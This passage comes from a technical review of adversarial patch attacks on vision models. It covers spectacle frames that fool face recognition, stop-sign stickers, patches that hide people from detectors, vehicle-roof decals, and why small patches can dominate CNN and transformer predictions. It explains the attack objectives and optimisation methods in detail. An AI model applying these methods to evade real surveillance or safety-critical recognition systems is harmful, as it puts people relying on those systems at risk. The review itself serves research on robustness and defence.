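Eykholt and colleagues instead take each distinct colour in the patch, multiply together its distances to all the printable colours, and add up the products. Both versions give zero when every colour in the patch is printable, but otherwise they can differ greatly. With values from 0 to 1, a colour that lies 0.5 from each of 30 printable colours scores 0.5 in the first version and about a billionth in the second. The product version also counts each distinct colour once, however much of the patch it fills.

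The total loss is the attack loss plus a weighted sum of the penalties. Thys and colleagues set the weights by experiment. The penalties are not strict limits, so the optimised patch can still contain an unprintable colour or an area of noise if it helps the attack enough.

### Spectacle frames

Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames, which they designed using these penalties. They optimised each pattern over a set of images so that it would not depend on a single pose.

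The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that wearers evaded recognition over 80% of the time. Their success at impersonating a chosen person varied with the person. Boing Boing (2016) reported that the system identified one male wearer as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87% accuracy, and that the researchers used about 40 images of each person they wanted to impersonate.

These conditions favoured the attack. Brown and colleagues note that each pair of frames was made for one attacker's face and a fixed orientation, and Eykholt and colleagues add that distance and lighting hardly changed.

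### One sticker for any scene

Brown and colleagues averaged the loss for their universal patch over different photographs as well as placements, so the pattern couldn't rely on any particular background. In their strongest general test, they trained one patch on five ImageNet classifiers at once. To test each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 photographs.

They also pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, the target class. It did much worse than the optimised patches, so putting a picture of the target into the scene doesn't explain why the patches work.

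A universal, targeted patch that also had to fool an unfamiliar network needed far more area than an attack on one known image. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) measured success against an object detector relative to white patches of the same size and position. Patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels, about 2% of the image, never exceeded 50% success. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.8% of the image, success passed 90%, and larger patches added little. That comparison used only eight test images.

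Brown and colleagues demonstrated their patch in the physical world but did not report a success rate. A classifier labelled a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence, then as a toaster with 99% confidence when they put the printed sticker beside it. The sticker also had some effect on a phone app it had not been trained against, but only when the sticker filled a large part of the picture. They suggest that this result may have been weaker because they did not include a printability penalty.

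### Real photographs of a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues thought that artificial rotations and brightness changes might miss some of what happens to a real sign. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), therefore trains on photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, together with artificially altered versions. Its objective is

δ* = arg min over δ of λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

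Here M is the mask, xᵢ is one of the photographs, f is the classifier, and J is the loss for the target class y*. Tᵢ moves the perturbation with the sign, so if the sign is at an angle in the photograph, the stickers are too. The first term penalises large perturbations, and λ sets how strongly.

They chose the mask in two stages. First they optimised the perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty on the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm) that favours changing only a few places. The places that changed showed where the classifier was most vulnerable, so they drew a sticker-shaped mask over those areas and optimised again within it.

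The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built from public collections of US and German road signs, with US stop signs substituted into the German set. The stationary tests covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet. In the drive-by tests, a phone on a car filmed the approach at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the wrong speed limit that the researchers had chosen.

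| Perturbation of the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | US signs | 67% | – |
| Abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German set | 80% | 87.5% |

Four of the graffiti stickers' five failures in the stationary tests happened at 5 feet, the closest distance, so lost resolution can't explain those four. The abstract stickers sometimes succeeded only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the US classifier gave the false speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31.

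The researchers also cropped every image by hand to put the sign where the classifier required it. When they cropped the abstract-sticker images partly at random, the targeted success rate fell to 70% for the US classifier and 60% for the German one. Frames from the same drive towards a sign look much alike, so the percentages are weaker evidence than they would be from the same number of separate trials.

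The attacked signs were compared with a clean sign, not with one carrying arbitrary stickers. This is a modest weakness for the targeted rates, since arbitrary stickers would seldom cause a sign to be misread as one particular speed limit. It matters more for the untargeted rates under random cropping (90% and 100%), because any sticker that hid enough of the sign could raise them.

### Hiding a person from a detector

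A patch that hides someone from a detector has to suppress every box that would reveal them. Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, a detector that divides an image into a grid and proposes five boxes per cell, or 845 boxes for an image 416 pixels square. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and a score for each class.

The patch also had to work on people, who vary far more than stop signs. Thys and colleagues ran the detector on pedestrian photographs and pasted the patch at a fixed position within each box it found, so they needed no human labels. Their attack loss was the highest objectness score left in the image, so each step targeted the box that still scored highest.

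They tried three versions of the loss and measured recall, the share of people that the detector still found. Recall without a patch was 100% because the detector's own output was used as the correct answer. A patch of random noise reduced it to 87.1%. Patches optimised to lower only the "person" score reduced it to 77.6%, those optimised to lower the product of the person and objectness scores to 39.3%, and those optimised to lower objectness alone to 26.5%.

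Lowering the person score often made the detector relabel the box as another object. One patch optimised on the product of the person and objectness scores came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector reported a teddy bear. The objectness loss avoided this problem because it lowered the detector's confidence that the box contained any object.

The best patch lowered recall by 73.5 points. Covering part of the person with noise would have lowered it by about 13 points, so the patch's pattern accounts for most of the effect, but not all of it.

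Thys and colleagues also printed a patch about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it. They say it worked quite well if held in the right place, but give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

### Building a patch from clusters

Total variation discourages fine detail but does not determine what should replace it. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, build the patch from superpixels, small groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. They aim to make the patch tolerate changes of scale, such as those caused by distance.

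Bagley and colleagues add a step before the random transformations. An algorithm called SLIC assigns each pixel to the cluster nearest to it in position and colour, then gives every pixel the average colour of its cluster. Earlier work fixed the clusters before training, but Bagley and colleagues let the clusters change during training.

Clustering the pixels complicates the gradient, because a pixel jumps from one cluster to another and the jump has no useful gradient. The method therefore holds the cluster assignments fixed while it computes the gradient. Each pixel then receives the average gradient of its cluster, so all the pixels in a cluster change together. SLIC regroups the pixels on the next pass, which lets the cluster boundaries shift.

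In digital tests against YOLOv2, two clustered patches reduced average precision to 22.2% and 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for Thys and colleagues' patch and 92.2% for random noise. Clustering a patch only after training did not help, and gave an average precision of 30.6%. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 clusters worked poorly, and adding more clusters beyond that number did not improve the results.

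The margin over the older patch is hard to judge. Bagley and colleagues trained patches with up to 216 combinations of settings and compared two of those patches with the older one. If they picked the two for their scores, the comparison overstates the new method's advantage. They also trained a version of the older patch without the non-printability penalty. This should have given the software more freedom, but the attack was much weaker, with an average precision of 44.6%. Differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the reported improvement.

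The physical tests used a screen to display patches in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities and characters, so that patches could be swapped without moving anything. The camera filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down, with a blank screen and random noise as controls. The clustered patches lowered the detector's scores more than the older patch at most distances and angles, though the results were erratic and all the patches tended to weaken with distance.

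That result favours the clustered patches but doesn't establish why they did better. If resistance to scaling were the reason, their advantage should grow as the camera moves away, and Bagley and colleagues don't claim that it did. A screen also avoids a printer's colour errors. With real people, both kinds of patch often failed when the person moved or turned the patch. The researchers also tested the patches physically on detectors they had not trained against, but considered the results too poor to report.

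### Measuring the printer's colours

Most attacks use a generic list of printable colours. Shrestha and colleagues tested the colour constraint more directly, using the vehicle-roof decals discussed earlier. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and measured what their own printer had produced. The printed colours were about 46% less chromatic, or vivid, than the requested ones.

They then optimised two decals that shared 17 recorded settings and differed only in their inks. One used colours spaced evenly through the full digital range (the colour cube), and the other used the measured colours. Their method forces the patch back into the permitted set at every step, so the software can't use an unprintable colour to strengthen the attack, as it could with a penalty. The researchers repeated each optimisation three times and tested the decals on 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles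 that they had not used in training.

The models included detectors and segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. A closed-set segmentation model uses a fixed list of classes, while an open-vocabulary one accepts a written description such as "a car". As a control, the researchers also tested each model on an ordinary, unoptimised cargo design of the same size. They define net success as the attack's success rate minus the control's. The table gives average success rates before this subtraction, for the models with the clearest differences.

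| Model | Same-size control | Colour cube | Measured inks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101, closed-set | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0, closed-set | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| SegFormer-B2, closed-set | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, "a car", open-vocabulary | 32.6% | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| FCOS, detector | 4.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n, detector | 3.7% | 6.2% | 4.4% |

The measured inks raised net success on three of the six closed-set segmentation models. Two others changed in the same direction, but their runs overlapped, and the sixth showed no difference beyond noise. Net success fell on the open-vocabulary model and on two of the four detectors. DeepLabv3's large gain applies to a small part of the test, because the model found only 27% of the vehicles even without a decal.

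Shrestha and colleagues trained 11 more decals against SegFormer-B0 to test whether duller colours help by steering the software away from detail that the camera would lose. The results contradicted this explanation, since palettes as vivid as the colour cube worked about as well as the measured one. The number of inks made no consistent difference either. Three palettes with the same number of inks and nearly the same lightness and vividness, but different hues, had success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Particular colours therefore seem to matter, but nobody has identified why.

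Both decals already had limits on detail and design, so the results don't show that physical limits have no effect on success. In a separate comparison on SegFormer-B0, a smaller decal succeeded 4.2% of the time with no such limits and 0.1% with all of them.

Requiring one decal to work from every view also lowered the success rate. On 24 selected views, the printable decal succeeded 41.7% of the time. Decals optimised separately for each view, under the same colour and detail limits but without simulated printing errors, succeeded every time.

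An ordinary design of the same size, used as a control, achieved roughly 60% to 90% of the optimised decals' success on three of the four detectors, and just over a third on Faster R-CNN. On YOLOv8n, the optimised decals achieved 4.4% and the ordinary design 3.7%, so the adversarial pattern cannot be credited with all of the decals' success.

### No successes in 21 photographs

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed the measured-ink decal and put it on two die-cast model vehicles. They photographed each vehicle with and without the decal from the same position, at distances that reproduced the view from a drone. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched altitudes used in the simulation. In those 21 pairs, the detector RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the decal.

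If the true success rate is p, the chance of 21 independent failures is (1 − p)²¹. This drops to 5% when p is 13.3%, which is why Shrestha and colleagues give 13.3% as the upper bound with 95% confidence. Their simulated rate for a camera looking almost straight down was 12.1%, and at that rate 21 failures would still happen about 7% of the time. The test therefore can't establish whether printed decals do worse than simulated ones or equally well.

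The bound may also be too tight, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always succeeded or failed together, there would be seven independent trials, and the bound would rise to 35%.

Even the 12.1% is hard to compare with the physical result, which concerns a detector. In simulation, the success rate against detectors never exceeded 11% at any viewing angle. Against RetinaNet, it averaged 5.1% for the measured-ink decal and 3.4% for the ordinary design. At those rates, 21 straight failures would occur about a third of the time with the measured-ink decal and about half the time with the ordinary one, so the photographs could hardly reveal a difference between them.

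The decals were never physically tested on the models where they had worked best in simulation. The segmentation model outlined the vehicle well enough to attack in only five of the 24 clean photographs. The detector missed one vehicle with a decal, but Shrestha and colleagues excluded that pair of photographs from the bound because it was taken from closer than the simulated range.

They estimate that distinguishing a 12.1% success rate from zero would take on the order of 100 pairs. Distinguishing RetinaNet's 5.1% from the control's 3.4% would take roughly 2,000 independent photographs of each decal, according to a standard sample-size calculation.

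## Why can a small region change a model's whole prediction?

A patch that covers 2% of a photograph can change a model's prediction, even though the object is often still in plain view. This is possible because most image models combine evidence from the whole image before they choose a class, and ordinary designs don't limit how much one region can contribute.

Researchers support their explanations of this effect with attribution maps and interventions. An attribution map shows which parts of an image a prediction depends on, according to a chosen measure. In an intervention, researchers change one part of the mechanism and test whether the attack gets weaker or stronger. Interventions are better evidence because different attribution measures can give opposite results for the same patch.

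### Averaging local evidence

ResNet-50, a convolutional network used in many patch experiments, reduces a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Each cell holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what the network has detected around that point. The network averages the 49 vectors and computes its class scores from the average. Because both steps are linear, computing scores for each cell and then averaging them would give the same result, as Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) point out in *PatchGuard*. Each cell therefore contributes its own score for every class.

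Suppose 45 cells each favour the true class over a wrong one by 1 point, and a patch controls the other four. The true class leads by 45 points, so the four patch cells must favour the wrong class by an average of more than 45 / 4 = 11.25 points each to reverse the result. An ordinary network has no cap that prevents this. If each cell could contribute at most 1 point either way, the true class would still win by at least 41 points.

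Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, then worked out which class each cell would have predicted alone. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 59.9% of these local predictions were wrong even without a patch. With the patch, 84.4% were wrong, and the network misclassified 99.9% of the images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, 44% of the local predictions were still right under attack, but the network misclassified 99.1% of the images. The patches tended to produce extremely high local scores for the wrong class, which helps to explain how they changed the network's prediction even when many local predictions were right.

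Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, estimated how large the feature vectors must become. For a 7 by 7 grid, their formula reduces to

R > 49 / (√2 · K)

- R is the largest change the patch makes to any cell's vector, divided by the average length of the clean vectors.
- K is the patch's total influence on all the cells divided by its influence on the cell it affects most. It is roughly the number of cells that the patch affects strongly.
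- √2 comes from assuming that the change points in the best possible direction, raising the wrong class's score and lowering the true one's together.

If K is 4, R must exceed 8.7, which agrees with the example above. Each of the four cells has to go from favouring the true class by 1 point to opposing it by 11.25, a change of 12.25, and 12.25 / √2 is 8.7. For patches covering 5% of the image, Yu and colleagues estimated a minimum of 2.2, which corresponds to a K of about 16. They measured a ratio above the minimum in 99.2% of the test images. When they limited the length of the vectors inside the network, universal patches did less damage, which is experimental evidence for this explanation.

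### How far a patch's influence spreads

A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. Xiang and colleagues give the largest number of cells that a patch can reach along one side of the grid as

w = ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

where p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the receptive field, s is the distance between the centres of neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. All three distances are in pixels. In ResNet-50, r is 483 and s is 32. For a patch 32 pixels wide the formula gives 17, more than the seven cells in a row, so the patch can reach every cell from anywhere in the image. If r were only 17, the answer would be 2, and the patch could affect at most a block of four cells.

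In practice, a patch's influence fades quickly with distance, because each cell depends mostly on the centre of its receptive field. Yu and colleagues describe the effective receptive field as roughly bell-shaped. In theory, a network with four times as many layers has a receptive field about four times as wide, but an effective field only about twice as wide. A patch therefore changes the nearest cells strongly and distant ones weakly. The nearest cells need very large values to outweigh the rest.

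A patch's position also matters. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that patches near the centre fooled ResNets more often than patches in the corners. This could have been because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually central, so they repeated the test on photographs with the object in a corner. Patches near the centre still worked best. They suggest that central pixels affect more of the network.

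### Hiding evidence and adding evidence

In the 49-cell example, a patch that only hid what was beneath it would set its four cells to zero, and the true class would still lead by 45 points. An attacker who can only hide evidence has to cover most of it, but a patch that adds evidence for another class can change the prediction while covering only a small area.

Single-colour patches nearly separate the effect of removing information from the effect of adding evidence for another class. Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *PatchAttack*, argue that such a patch removes information but adds none. They found that single-colour patches could cause errors but did not work as targeted attacks, while patches with a texture typical of the target class did. However, coloured patches worked better than grey ones, which suggests that colour alone can add some evidence.

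A patch can also help a model recognise an object. *Unadversarial Examples* (2020) describes printed patches optimised to make a classifier predict the correct class. Attaching a patch raised the classifier's accuracy from 22% to 83% on a toy racing car and from 39% to 56% on a coffee pot. Covering part of an object would not normally make it easier to recognise, so the patches must have added evidence for the correct class.

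### Is the patch more salient than the object?

A photograph may contain several things, but the training data gives it only one label, so a classifier has to learn to pick out the most salient one. Brown and colleagues suggested that their universal patch works because it is far more salient to the network than any real object, though they did not test this explanation. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) similarly describes the patch as a "deep net toaster" that overrides the other classes even if people don't see a toaster in it.

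Karmon and colleagues used gradients to test whether a patch works by holding the network's attention. They took a picture of a killer whale that the network classified as a "baseball" because of their patch, and adjusted the whole image in small steps until the network classified it as a killer whale again. They then added up the changes at each pixel. They expected most of the changes to fall inside the patch, but many fell on the whale's body. In other examples, with patches for "iPod" and "tree frog", the changes were mostly outside the patch.

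This doesn't rule out Brown and colleagues' explanation, because a gradient measures the effect of a further small change, not how much a region already contributes. In the averaging example, adding one point to any cell changes the total by the same amount, whether that cell holds 1 point or 11. A patch can therefore determine the model's prediction without standing out on a gradient map. Yu and colleagues made patches with Karmon and colleagues' method and found exceptionally large feature vectors where the patches lay.

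Gu and colleagues' measurements on ResNet-50 fit this interpretation. A patch covering 0.5% of the image accounted for 0.42% of the gradient, roughly in proportion to its area, even though patches of that size fooled the network on 30.6% of images.

### Suppression beneath a decal

Shrestha and colleagues used Grad-CAM to investigate whether their vehicle-roof decals shifted the model's evidence for "vehicle" onto the decal or reduced that evidence at the decal's location. Grad-CAM makes a heat map by weighting a network's internal features according to how strongly each one raises the score for a chosen class.

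On clean images, the heat map for "vehicle" covered the vehicle. With a decal in place, the map faded beneath the decal and did not shift elsewhere, and at most 6% of the activation lay inside the decal's outline. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the decals suppressed evidence for the vehicle. They limit this conclusion to segmentation models because their detector heat maps did not line up with the vehicles.

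This result doesn't contradict the salience explanation for Brown and colleagues' patch. A segmentation model labels each pixel separately, so one region can't determine the prediction for the whole image through a final average. The map also shows evidence for only one class, so a decal that added strong evidence for "road" would look as dark as one that only hid the roof.

Counts of misclassified pixels give better evidence of whether the decal works by hiding part of the vehicle. The printable decal caused SegFormer-B0 to misclassify 11.1% of the vehicle's pixels beneath the decal's outline and only 1.9% of those outside it. Covering alone could produce this pattern. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded on 8.2% of views, compared with 12.7% for the decal. The cargo design used as the main control had almost never succeeded against this model, so the effect of covering a roof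 depends heavily on what covers it.

Shrestha and colleagues also measured how far the effect spread with decals they had optimised separately for single images, to find out whether the model itself kept the effect local. The table shows the share of vehicle pixels that each kind of decal removed on 24 test images. "Free" decals had no limits on colour or detail.

| Decal | Beneath the decal | Outside the decal |
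|---|---|---|
| One for all images, printable | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| One for all images, free | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| One per image, printable limits | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| One per image, free | 48.4% | 47.0% |

A decal made for one image could erase most of the vehicle from the model's prediction, including parts the decal didn't touch. These decals are not realistic attacks, since the researchers tested each only on the image it was made for. The other decals had only local effects because a single design had to work on every vehicle and from every height.

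### How one token can dominate a transformer

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. A 224 by 224 image gives 196 tokens. In each layer, every token collects information from the others through attention. The model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j is

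aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where qᵢ is token i's query, kⱼ is token j's key, d is the length of these vectors, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The output for token i is the average of all the values, weighted by aᵢⱼ.

If all 196 attention scores are equal, each token gets a weight of about 0.5%. If one key scores 10 points above the rest, its weight rises to 99%, because exp(10) is about 22,000. ResNet-50's final average gives every cell a fixed weight of 1/49, so an attacker has to make the evidence larger, while in a transformer the attacker can also increase the weight. If the patch's key matches nearly every query, nearly every token receives the patch's information.

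Gu and colleagues compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with a ResNet-50 of similar size that they trained in the same way. They lined up each adversarial patch with one of the transformer's squares. They also damaged squares with ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. The figures are the shares of images each model then got wrong.

| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
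| 1 adversarial square | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial squares | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial squares | 87.2% | 100% |
| 96 corrupted squares | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 corrupted squares | 43.4% | 22.1% |

The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network to ordinary damage but more vulnerable to an attack. Attention maps suggest this is because the model gave little weight to corrupted squares and more to adversarial ones. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks, but found that the ranking depends on how many pixels the attack changes in each square and by how much.

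Gu and colleagues then divided the attention scores by a constant greater than 1, which evens out the weights. This made the transformers harder to fool and hardly affected their accuracy on clean images. In the example above, dividing by 2 cuts the dominant token's weight from 99% to 43%. An attacker could still restore the 99% by raising the score gap from 10 to 20, if the model can produce a gap that large.

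MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into squares but has no attention, misclassified 31.4% of attacked images, about the same as ResNet-50. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the smoothing test because the networks differ in other ways too.

An attack may also fail because it was poorly optimised. When Shrestha and colleagues attacked a Swin-based segmentation model in 2026, the loss rose by 8% during optimisation, but it fell by 12% on a matched convolutional model. They treat the Swin result as an optimisation failure, so it can't count as evidence that local attention protects a model.

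In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) identified one reason ordinary attacks can underestimate this weakness. The gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values, so the optimiser mostly changes the values. The researchers added a second loss that directly raises the scores between the queries and the patch's key.

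The test used 1,000 ImageNet images with a 16-pixel square in the top left corner. The models marked "384" take larger images, so the patch covers 0.17% of the area instead of 0.5%. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly.

| Model | No attack | Ordinary loss | With attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
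| ViT-B-384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |

The ordinary loss had already reduced ViT-T's accuracy to zero, so we can't use that result to judge whether attacking attention helps. ViT-B-384 provides clearer evidence that it does, although DeiT-B-384's accuracy barely changed. Placing the patch in the corner also makes ResNet-50 look more robust than it is, because ResNet-50 is most vulnerable to patches in the centre.

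Their strongest evidence comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. They placed a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image near the top left corner and ignored any detection that lay mostly under it. On one version of DETR, a patch optimized with the ordinary loss cut average precision from 54.4% to 31.8%. A patch optimized with a loss that targeted only the attention in the transformer's first layer, and ignored the detector's output, cut it to 2.1%. Drawing attention to the patch was therefore enough to hide objects elsewhere in the image. The effect varied across the four versions of DETR, and with smaller patches the attention loss alone did no better than the ordinary loss on two of them.

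Brown and colleagues expected that a toaster patch would not affect a detector's other predictions. The DETR results show that a patch can affect them if the attacker designs it to, but not what a toaster patch would do.

All these transformer tests were digital, and a sticker in front of a camera would rarely line up with the model's squares. When a finished patch was moved by one pixel, DeiT-tiny, a smaller transformer, misclassified only about 2.5% of images, compared with 28–29% when the patch was moved by exactly one square. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) states that earlier transformer patches required such alignment. But when Gu and colleagues attacked DeiT-small with patches at random positions, they still succeeded on 47.9% of images, so misalignment weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it.

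### Texture bias

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely more on surface texture than on overall shape. This could explain why a patch needs so little area, since a small square can hold a sample of fur but not the outline of a mountain. Karmon and colleagues' universal patches often contained fur or eyes typical of the target class. On photographs of bananas, their "baseball" patch produced the target class 98% of the time and their "volcano" patch only 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with distinctive local detail are easier targets, though they tested only 14 target classes.

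Transformers can also use local detail without the overall shape. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) describes training a transformer on images cut into shuffled or rotated blocks. The features that survived this transformation were useful for classification, but relying on them made the model less robust. This is only indirect evidence about adversarial patches.

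Other results count against texture bias as a general explanation. Brown and colleagues' photograph of a real toaster had the right texture but was much less effective than their optimised patches. Yang and colleagues found that training networks to rely on shape made them no more robust to the textured patches in that study. The patches that disabled DETR through its attention had no target object, so they could not have worked by imitating one's texture.

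## How does a reinforcement-learning agent choose and place textured patches?

An attacker who sees only a model's scores can't compute its gradients. One alternative is to optimise patches on another network and hope that they transfer. Yang and colleagues tried this, using the gradients of VGG19, a convolutional network, to make a patch for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The patches covered 9% of each photograph and produced the target class 98.2% of the time on VGG19, but at most 1.7% on four other networks.

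Yang and colleagues' method, PatchAttack, cuts patches from a library of ready-made textures. A small neural network, the agent, uses reinforcement learning to learn which texture to use and where to put it. The agent tries a texture and a position, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to a high reward.

### The texture library

The library needs textures that networks associate with a class, such as an animal's fur, without the outline of the whole object. Yang and colleagues describe texture with Gram matrices, which they took from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. Each layer of VGG19 produces a stack of feature maps, and each map records how strongly one feature appears at every position in the image. A layer's Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of features:

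G_ab = Σₚ F_a(p) · F_b(p)

Here F_a(p) is the strength of feature a at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose a layer has four positions and a "stripes" feature has strengths 1, 0, 1 and 0. The entry for "stripes" and "orange" is 2 if the "orange" feature has the same strengths, and 0 if its strengths are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Shuffling the positions in the same way for both features doesn't change the result, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where they occur.

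Yang and colleagues built the library from ImageNet's training photographs in four steps:

1. They ran Grad-CAM on VGG19 to make a heat map of each photograph, scaled from 0 to 1, and kept only regions above 0.8. This removed most of the background.
2. They computed Gram matrices at four layers and joined them into one list of about 348,000 numbers.
3. For each class, they sorted the lists into 30 clusters of similar textures and took the centre of each cluster.
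4. For each centre, they started from random noise and adjusted the image over 10,000 steps until its Gram matrices matched.

This gave them 30,000 textures, which they could reuse against any ImageNet model. They left VGG networks out of their attack tests because they had used one to make the textures.

### Five choices for each patch

The agent places a patch by choosing five numbers in sequence: two for the patch's position in the photograph, one for which of the class's 30 textures to use, and two for the point in that texture from which to cut the patch. The researchers fix the patch's size in advance. On a 224 by 224 photograph, a square patch covering 4% of the image is about 45 pixels wide and contains about 6,000 colour values, so the agent has far fewer combinations to search than if it chose every colour value.

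The agent is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, followed by one ordinary layer. It carries a memory from step to step, so its choice of texture can depend on the position it has already chosen for the patch. At each step it assigns a probability to every option, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. After the fifth choice, the software pastes the patch into the photograph and sends the result to the model under attack, which counts as one query.

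Each agent adds only one patch. If the best patch it finds doesn't fool the model, the software leaves that patch in place and trains another agent to add a second, and so on up to a set limit.

### From scores to rewards

For textured patches, the reward r depends only on the model's scores:

- **Targeted attack:** r = ln y′, where y′ is the score of the target class.
- **Untargeted attack:** r = ln(1 − y), where y is the score of the true class.

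A layout that gives the target class a score of 0.01 receives a reward of ln 0.01 = −4.61, while one that gives it 0.5 receives −0.69. Because of the logarithm, a small improvement raises the reward more when the score is low. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69, as much as going from 0.25 to 0.5.

Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, give the untargeted reward as ln(y′ − y), where y is the true class's score and y′ is the score of some other class. This can't be correct, because the true class starts with the higher score in any photograph the model classifies correctly, so y′ − y is negative and has no real logarithm.

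The agent's weights change so as to reduce the loss

L = −r · ln P

where P is the probability that the agent gave to the choices it made. Both rewards in the example are negative, so this loss alone would make both layouts less likely, though the worse one would lose more. Yang and colleagues subtract a baseline from the rewards. If the baseline were the average of the two, −2.65, the adjusted rewards would be −1.96 and +1.96, and training would make the better layout more likely. The gradient passes only through the agent's own probabilities, so the attacker never needs the gradient of the target model.

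PatchAttack also has a monochrome variant, in which the agent chooses two opposite corners for each of three rectangles. The rectangles are either all grey or in colours that the agent picks. Because the agent controls their size, the reward includes a penalty for the area they cover.

### Results on ImageNet

Yang and colleagues attacked four networks using 1,000 randomly chosen validation photographs. They allowed 10,000 queries per photograph for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. Their baseline was Fawzi and Frossard's random search for grey rectangles. It uses Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which proposes random changes and decides partly by chance whether to keep each one, favouring those that help.

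These are the untargeted results for ResNet-50, with a limit of eight textured patches, each covering 2% of the image:

| Attack | Still classified correctly | Area covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | – | – |
| Grey rectangles, random search | 0.4% | 18.05% | 10,000 |
| Grey rectangles, agent | 0.0% | 6.57% | 9,659 |
| Coloured rectangles, agent | 0.0% | 5.41% | 9,681 |
| Textured patches, agent | 0.3% | 3.10% | 983 |

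Every method fooled the network almost every time, so the methods differ only in patch area and number of queries. An average area of 3.10% means that one or two textured patches were usually enough. The query count for random search is fixed, because that method always takes 10,000 samples and keeps the best.

Targeted attacks separated the methods much more clearly:

| Attack | Classified as the target | Area covered | Queries |
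|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, random search | 23.2% | 71.54% | 50,000 |
| Coloured rectangles, agent | 25.9% | 18.45% | 28,361 |
| Textured patches of 2%, agent | 97.6% | 7.80% | 15,728 |
| Textured patches of 4%, agent | 99.7% | 9.97% | 8,643 |
| Textured patches of 10%, agent | 100% | 15.36% | 3,747 |

Plain rectangles failed about three-quarters of the time, even when they hid most of the photograph. With textures, the attacker could use larger patches to reduce the number of queries, or smaller patches that hid less of the photograph but took more queries.

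### Is it the agent or the textures?

The random search in the tables had no textures, so it differs from the agent in both search method and patch content. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues gave the random search the same texture library. With patches of 4%, it then reached the target class in 99.8% of photographs, compared with 99.7% for the agent, and covered only slightly more of the image. It needed 14,345 queries, compared with 8,643 for the agent. In the untargeted test it needed about 3,520, compared with 1,137. So the textures explain why targeted attacks succeed, and the agent mainly reduces the number of queries.

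Even that saving may not require reinforcement learning. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler random search. At each step it changes the location and colours of the current perturbation, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The changes start large and shrink over the search. The method uses no texture library or second network, yet the researchers report better results with its patches than with the textured version of PatchAttack.

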